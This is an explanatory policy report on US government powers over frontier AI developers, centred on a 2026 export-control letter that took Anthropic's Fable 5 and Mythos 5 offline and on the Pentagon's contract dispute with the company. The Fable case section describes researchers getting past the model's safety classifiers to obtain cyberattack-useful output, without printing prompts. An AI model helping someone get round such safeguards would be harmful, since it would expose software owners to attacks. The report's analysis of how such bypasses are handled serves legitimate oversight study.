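# Government policy tools for frontier AI and the risk of political or capricious use

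## What powers does a government have over AI developers, and when is their use political or arbitrary?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a model that qualified two years ago may now be ordinary. Few companies can build one. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

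Governments want a say over AI developers because of what their models can do and how much now depends on them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a defender patch them or an attacker break in, and officials also worry about models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The Pentagon wants AI for its classified systems and has fought with Anthropic over the limits a supplier may set. Investment in data centres has also sped up the US economy and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A president may therefore want to restrict a model and also want its developer to move faster.

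Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by July 2026, as Axios noted in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The executive branch has therefore used powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as exports, procurement and wartime production.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and letters

A statute is a law that Congress passes. An agency has only the powers that a statute or the Constitution gives it. A regulation is a general rule that an agency writes under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and collecting comments, which can take months. An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can tell them how to use the powers they have but cannot give them new ones, and the next president can cancel it. An official can also apply a statute or regulation to a single company by letter, often in private.

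In June 2026 the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a named export. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in response. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traced the letter to two legal sources. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of use by certain countries' military intelligence.

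Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up voluntary testing, with a disclaimer that nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions a stark contradiction of the order. They are hard to reconcile with it as policy, but they do not contradict it legally, because the disclaimer covers only the testing section and another section preserves any authority a statute gives an agency.

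The line between an announcement and a rule can be unclear. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of AI technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The original regulation had also been rushed. In a January 2025 letter to President Biden, posted by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC 2025), trade associations complained that agencies appeared to be bypassing the standard process and failing to consult industry.

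### The tools

Most of these tools leave the decision with the executive alone. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's civilian testing body, and a supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national-security grounds.

| Tool | Legal basis | Who decides | How fast | Must the government publish reasons? |
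|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act and BIS regulations | Commerce Department, mainly through BIS | A letter binds at once; a general rule takes longer | For a rule, normally; for a letter, no |
| Purchasing and exclusion | Procurement law, including 10 U.S.C. § 3252 for supply-chain risk in defence systems | The buying agency; for a Pentagon designation, its senior leadership | An agency can stop buying quickly; a designation needs a written finding first | Congress gets notice of a § 3252 designation; the public may see little |
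| Pre-release testing | Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements with developers | The developer chooses whether to take part; the National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No; the order calls for a classified benchmark |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 statute that Congress renews periodically | The president and the departments that act for him | Soon after a presidential finding or agency order | Subsidies need a presidential finding; an order to one firm may stay private |
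| Shareholdings | No general statute; each deal relies on the law behind the money, as the 2025 Intel stake did on chip subsidies | The White House and the department with the funds | As fast as the two sides can negotiate | No general duty |
| Grant conditions | The law that funds the programme, plus the agency's terms | The granting agency | Usually the next funding round | Terms, usually; reasons for refusing one applicant, usually not |
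| Informal pressure | None | Any official who holds one of the other tools | One phone call | No |

An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, with no public notice or comment, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). BIS used these letters before the dispute over AI models, writing to chip companies in 2022 ahead of a general rule on exports to China. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a trade lawyer complained that the restrictions did not appear on any public control list and did not apply equally. There is still a sound case for speed. If strangers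 can get working attack code from a model, months of public comment would defeat the purpose of the restriction, and a published account of the flaw might teach others to use it.

The Defense Production Act is broader and mostly untried for AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal inventory from 2024, ranks it first among the powers a government might use. Title I lets the president make companies prioritize certain contracts. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, though no president has used that power since the Cold War. Title III pays for industrial capacity through subsidies, loans and purchases. Title VII lets the government demand information, and it gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved.

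In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, using the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act. President Trump cancelled the order in 2025. LawAI found the public arguments against Biden's use of the power legally weak, but considered the use unusual because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, while this order created an open-ended duty to report. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Act is unlikely to be a stable basis for government review of models. The two views are compatible because a power to collect information is much narrower than a power to delay a release.

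Both parties have stretched the Defense Production Act. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists its use for the pandemic under Trump and Biden, for clean energy under Biden, and for minerals and energy in Trump's second term. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime law that has become a general tool of economic intervention. The Act came up in the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*), but Trump had not invoked it by July, according to Axios. Congress renews most of the Act for short periods. It had extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee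 (2026) included a further extension in the stopgap funding bill it drafted in August.

Grants give officials less influence over developers. Executive Order 14409 directs the White House budget office to look for grant money that could go to applicants building AI tools that detect software flaws. In *The White House Chapter*, the Center for American Progress, now a critic of executive power over AI, listed grants, contracts and the Defense Production Act among existing policy tools.

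Informal pressure needs no legal basis of its own because it is backed by the government's other tools. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the White House said no when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, and that Anthropic complied although the legal ground for the refusal was unclear. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the testing scheme as "voluntary" review backed by the threat of export controls. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

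The administration, by contrast, says the scheme is voluntary and, Axios reported, that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process very productive. He may well have meant it, but a company can feel pressure to agree to a request even without a threat if it has seen what happened to the last firm that refused one.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, is similarly ambiguous. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. In December, after a meeting with a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, according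 to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Industry also influences government. In May, a call from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, helped halt the signing of an earlier draft of the testing order, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Sacks reportedly passed on worries from parts of the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

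### Politicised use and capricious use

Politicised use means using a power to reward, punish or gain political advantage rather than for its stated purpose. Capricious use means treating similar cases differently, or changing a decision without reasons, whatever the motive. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

A government can apply a rule consistently and still use it for political ends. Suppose a minister decides which AI models hospitals may buy, and the founder of one developer, Alder, has paid for attack adverts against her. She looks through the available safety tests, finds one that Alder's model fails, and bans every model that fails it, including those of two other firms. She publishes the test and her reasons, but the decision is still political because she chose the test to hurt Alder. Decisions can also be arbitrary without any political aim.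 Suppose her successor, who doesn't want to help or hurt any developer, bans one model on Monday, clears another with the same test score on Tuesday because a different official had the file, and lifts the first ban on Friday without explanation. Developers could not plan around his decisions.

The law and the remedies differ for the two faults, so it helps to look for them separately. Six questions apply to any of the tools:

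1. Did the government give a specific reason, with evidence? "National security" is only a heading. A claim that a named method got the model to produce working attack code is something a second tester can check. Some evidence has to stay secret, but a reviewer with a security clearance can still see it.

2. Does the cited law fit? BIS guidance from May 2025 warned that export rules can apply when someone trains a model for a foreign military-intelligence service (BIS (2025) named China among the countries concerned). It takes a further argument to reach a lawyer in Canada who types a question into a finished model.

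3. Did the government treat similar firms alike? The comparison should be between models with similar abilities and safeguards. Secrecy makes it difficult: Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its testing framework.

4. Was the remedy proportionate? Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes steps: a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw, restricted access and more logging for a moderate one, and an emergency order only for an acute threat.

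5. Did the action follow a political dispute or a favour? Favours deserve as much attention as feuds. A firm that gets an exemption it did not earn will not complain, and its rivals may never hear of it.

6. Did the government state the conditions for lifting the measure? If it did, the company has a list of repairs to make. If it did not, the company has to guess what would please the officials in charge.

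The answers do not add up to a score. Officials may choose a poorly suited legal power in haste, and a harsh remedy may be the only one available at short notice. Several bad answers in the same case are harder to explain innocently.

### Why motive is hard to prove

A pretext is a stated official reason that is not the real one. Proving one means showing what officials actually had in mind, and the several people usually involved in a decision may have different purposes. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated a blow to a company he was already fighting. But the letter came from Commerce, and Kessler told Congress that it rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." Hegseth's remarks are good evidence of his own motives, but weaker evidence of Commerce's unless someone can show that the two departments acted together.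 That is hard to show because private letters and calls leave few records. Companies have motives too, and one with a flawed product has a strong incentive to blame politics.

Even clear proof of hostility between the government and a developer would not settle whether the developer's model is a security risk. A competent tester can find out whether a model helps attackers without knowing about the hostility. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration has earned no benefit of the doubt, but it grants that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Rasser sets aside the retaliation theory and argues that even a sound technical case calls for a structured process.

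A real flaw in one company's model does not show that officials would have imposed the same remedy on a company they liked. Nobody can test this directly, but looking at how officials treated a rival with a comparable model comes close, and it is usually better evidence of motive than a collection of angry posts.

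## How did one letter take two AI models offline worldwide?

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By 10 p.m. that Friday, it had switched both off for every customer worldwide because of a letter that dealt only with foreign nationals.

The two products run on the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. The safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work too, so that anyone who got past them would probably reach nothing dangerous. The company had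 told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the flaw when its researchers tested Fable in launch week. They got past the safeguards and obtained information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and then on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that the call was about something else and that the officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. When Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those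 of Anthropic's rivals.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a slightly different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials already had questions about Fable before Jassy spoke. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. Any of them that sells a competing model stood to gain from a shutdown. Amazon's report is hard to dismiss as sabotage because Amazon, as a large shareholder, would have been hurt by one.

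On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials discussed what to do. The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the next few hours. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic may have taken the earlier calls for a discussion and learned only at 1 p.m. that it faced an ultimatum, but that is a guess without a record of the calls.

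The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, with criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick cited his legal powers but gave no basis for using them, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted.

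### Why a ban on foreign nationals became a ban on everyone

The letter did not stop Americans in the United States from using Fable. The problem was the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule applies to an engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

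Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to check each user's nationality and immigration status, which it could not do reliably in real time. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic cut off everybody. Its own foreign staff also lost access, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

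Anthropic could in principle have avoided a general shutdown by continuing to serve business customers who vouched for the status of every employee, but it could hardly have arranged this by that evening. When the government let the first organisations back two weeks later, it exempted their foreign employees instead of requiring anyone to sort staff by nationality, which suggests that the difficulty was real. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) remarks in passing that a general shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Cutting off hundreds of millions of people did make the order's effects visible.

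Anthropic already withheld its most advanced models from users in adversary countries, according to Axios. The letter therefore newly excluded mostly citizens of friendly countries and foreigners living in America. They included staff at Britain's AI Security Institute who were testing the models at the time, The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

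### What did the bypass show?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the control after he declined. They would lift it once the fault was fixed. Other officials focused on the company's attitude. One said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had cost it the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another told Politico that the controls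 were a last resort after hours of begging, a remark repeated in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic replied on the Friday night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. On 30 June it added that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had all found the same vulnerabilities. It also said that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit the flaw, and that every other model it tried, at least eight of them, could do the same. The first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, a significant omission because such code turns a list of flaws into a possible attack.

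These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in getting its product back, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, though she got the report from Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, but this is weaker evidence than her reading of the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, this would be the most telling support, because Commerce's own secretary had treated the safeguards as inadequate.

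The government can still reasonably argue that the bypass implied a larger risk. Fable is Mythos behind a filter, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a few prompts got past the filter once, someone more skilled might get further, and nobody can recall attack code once a stranger has a copy. Anthropic answers that no developer can make a model immune to every bypass, so requiring immunity would stop all new releases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon found, but neither side could know on 12 June what somebody else might find next.

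Within two and a half weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Sacks was right that the company could fix the fault, but it is doubtful that anyone could have done so in 90 minutes.

Separately from Amazon's report, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, describe how the suspicion grew. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration believed had Chinese ties.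 A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some press accounts named, said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, so Amazon's report may have set off a measure that part of the government already wanted.

### How the models came back

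Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts believe no developer can supply them.

The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. More than 100 US institutions qualified, including large companies and government agencies, Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights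 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The controls on Fable lasted four more days, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. That order would make sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what its filters would stop, since they could check a named power company but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick told Brown that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then it had made several promises. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already cited a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments:

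- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and hand over its threat-intelligence reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
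- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The new classifier dealt with the flaw that Amazon reported, but the commitments go well beyond it. A company with its best products offline is in a poor position to refuse such requests. Still, calling the commitments extorted would be too simple, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Days before the letter, Amodei had also published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that independent assessment finds too dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

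Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure. With an agreed scale, both sides could have debated the flaw's severity on specific measures on 12 June, rather than whether it was "narrow" or a cyber weapon. But companies that sell or host models are writing the scale, so the government will want a say in the thresholds.

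*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. It is also legally fragile, because BIS can still send another letter without notice.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

One of Lutnick's two legal grounds, the military-intelligence rule (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for a ban on nationals of every country, and adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual support, but they know of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on such a finding. A Chinese agency could use a Canadian front company to obtain any sensitive product, but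 BIS does not normally respond by treating all Canadians as a risk.

Lutnick's other ground, the power in 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) to set interim controls, suits a worldwide control better because it has no list of countries. The same section also sets out an interagency and public-notice process. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

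Either way, Commerce still needed an export, which the Harvard essay argues was difficult to establish. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Fable's users send questions and get text back, but they never see its source code, design or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). On that reading, Commerce could restrict Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, but not a foreign customer in Texas.

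BIS itself told exporters in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has, BIS had said for years that it did not have this one.

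Commerce could answer that access to a model leaks the model through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Export rules do not treat giving a foreign person object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a deemed export if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code one.

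Rozenshtein found a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and those items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer that contained working attack code might therefore count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner would plainly release it. But Lutnick placed controls on the models as a whole. He did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled item that the models help someone build. To apply the argument to all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on the dispute about the bypass.

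Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible and the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain, but the two views are closer than they sound. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at its legal basis. He also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. His argument would support a narrower letter than the one Lutnick sent.

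Other lawyers disagree more sharply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as speech. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export law has always covered software and intangible technology, and that an official who fears a leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. Her advice about urgency is sound, but urgency does not give the government a power that the statute lacks.

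Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and to block its enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the directive exceeded the powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar reported in *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic did not join the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the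 administration for its partnership.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. No judge had ruled on whether a prompt can be an export, so Commerce's reading still stood.

### The six questions applied

Most of the legal commentary disagrees with Commerce that the cited law applies. The remaining questions depend on facts, several of which are still secret.

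The government had a specific reason that others could check, but Sacks gave it in a social media post and Lutnick left it out of the letter. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence by Friday night. So far as is publicly known, the government has not published the risk evaluation that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, cited to Congress, or said who carried it out. Amazon's report also remains private, as do the names of the other companies that called and the evidence about the group linked to China. It makes sense to keep the prompts and attack code secret, but the danger in naming the evaluators is harder to see.

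The remedy looks too broad for the flaw. A bypass of Fable's safeguards did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, whose version had fewer safeguards by design. The worry about Chinese access explains much better why Mythos was included, and it also fits § 744.22 better than the bypass does. Controlling the list of Mythos customers would have addressed that worry, and Lutnick adopted something like that on 26 June. In the government's defence, officials say they first took the milder step of asking Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and export law gave them no power to order a repair, though they might have allowed more than an afternoon.

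The action followed a political dispute. Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of scaring people to win regulation that suited it, and the company was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But the administration had approved Anthropic's first long list of Mythos users, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and the controls ended after 18 days. A government trying to cripple the company would have had little reason to lift them. The feud could still have had a less deliberate effect, by making officials quicker to read an argument from Amodei as defiance.

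Anthropic also had no clear list of what to fix. Sacks said that a patch would be enough, while other officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could achieve. On 18 June, the House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would make the decision. Eight days later, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the trusted partners, but he did not publish a standard for what was appropriate.

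Whether the government held Anthropic's rivals to the same standard depends on what it was judging. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic's own claims for Mythos 5 support that distinction. But if the concern was the help that Amazon's researchers got from Fable, the distinction fails, because GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could give the same help and stayed on sale. An American export control can do little to keep an ability from Chinese military intelligence if a Chinese company already offers it.

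OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day restrictions on Anthropic were first eased, provides a partial comparison. Officials had asked for the limit, so they were willing to restrict a company with which they had no public quarrel. But they asked before launch, without requiring a licence or threatening prosecution, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were using. Part of the difference may be timing, since Fable was already on the market when the complaint arrived. Commerce could explain much of the rest by publishing how it rated GPT-5.5 and other models on the ability that worried it in Fable, as the House members requested in their letter.

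## Can the government punish a developer by refusing to buy from it?

No company has a right to sell to the US government. An agency can prefer a rival's product, let a contract lapse, or end one early and pay for the work already done. It can also debar a contractor it thinks is dishonest or incompetent, which shuts the firm out of federal contracts for a time. The firm normally gets notice and a chance to answer first. When Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

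A refusal to buy starts to look like punishment when it goes beyond what the buyer needs. If the Pentagon wants a model that can pick and attack targets without a human, and Anthropic will not supply one, the Pentagon can buy from another company. Making the federal housing-finance regulator stop using Anthropic's models too does not help the Pentagon get that weapon. Motive also matters, because the Constitution generally bars officials from cancelling a contract because of what the contractor says in public.

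In early 2026 the government went well beyond refusing to buy from Anthropic. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether officials were protecting the military or punishing a critic.

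### How a contract dispute became a ban

In August, Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

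Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than the public, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It continued to prohibit the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine finds a target and fires on it by itself. Both prohibitions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

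In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept them.

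Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a lethal weapon on its own, an engineering claim that the Pentagon could test. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main argument was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's objection to this limit is stronger, because Congress decides what surveillance is lawful and a company that wants a stricter law can lobby for one. But a company can also decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, which does little harm if the customer has other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many.

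The Pentagon also worried that someone would have to interpret a contractual limit, possibly in the middle of an operation. For example, it may be unclear whether a drone is autonomous if a human picks the target area and the software picks the vehicle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations.

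Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military's partners and other agencies. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

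Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. An army can depend on a product and distrust its maker, so the threats are not strictly incompatible. But Hegseth presented them as two ways to get the same signature, which makes both look like bargaining tools.

On 26 February Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "woke company" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every agency to stop using its technology immediately. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out, and he threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic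 of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" and ordered the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and owns part of Anthropic, to choose between them.

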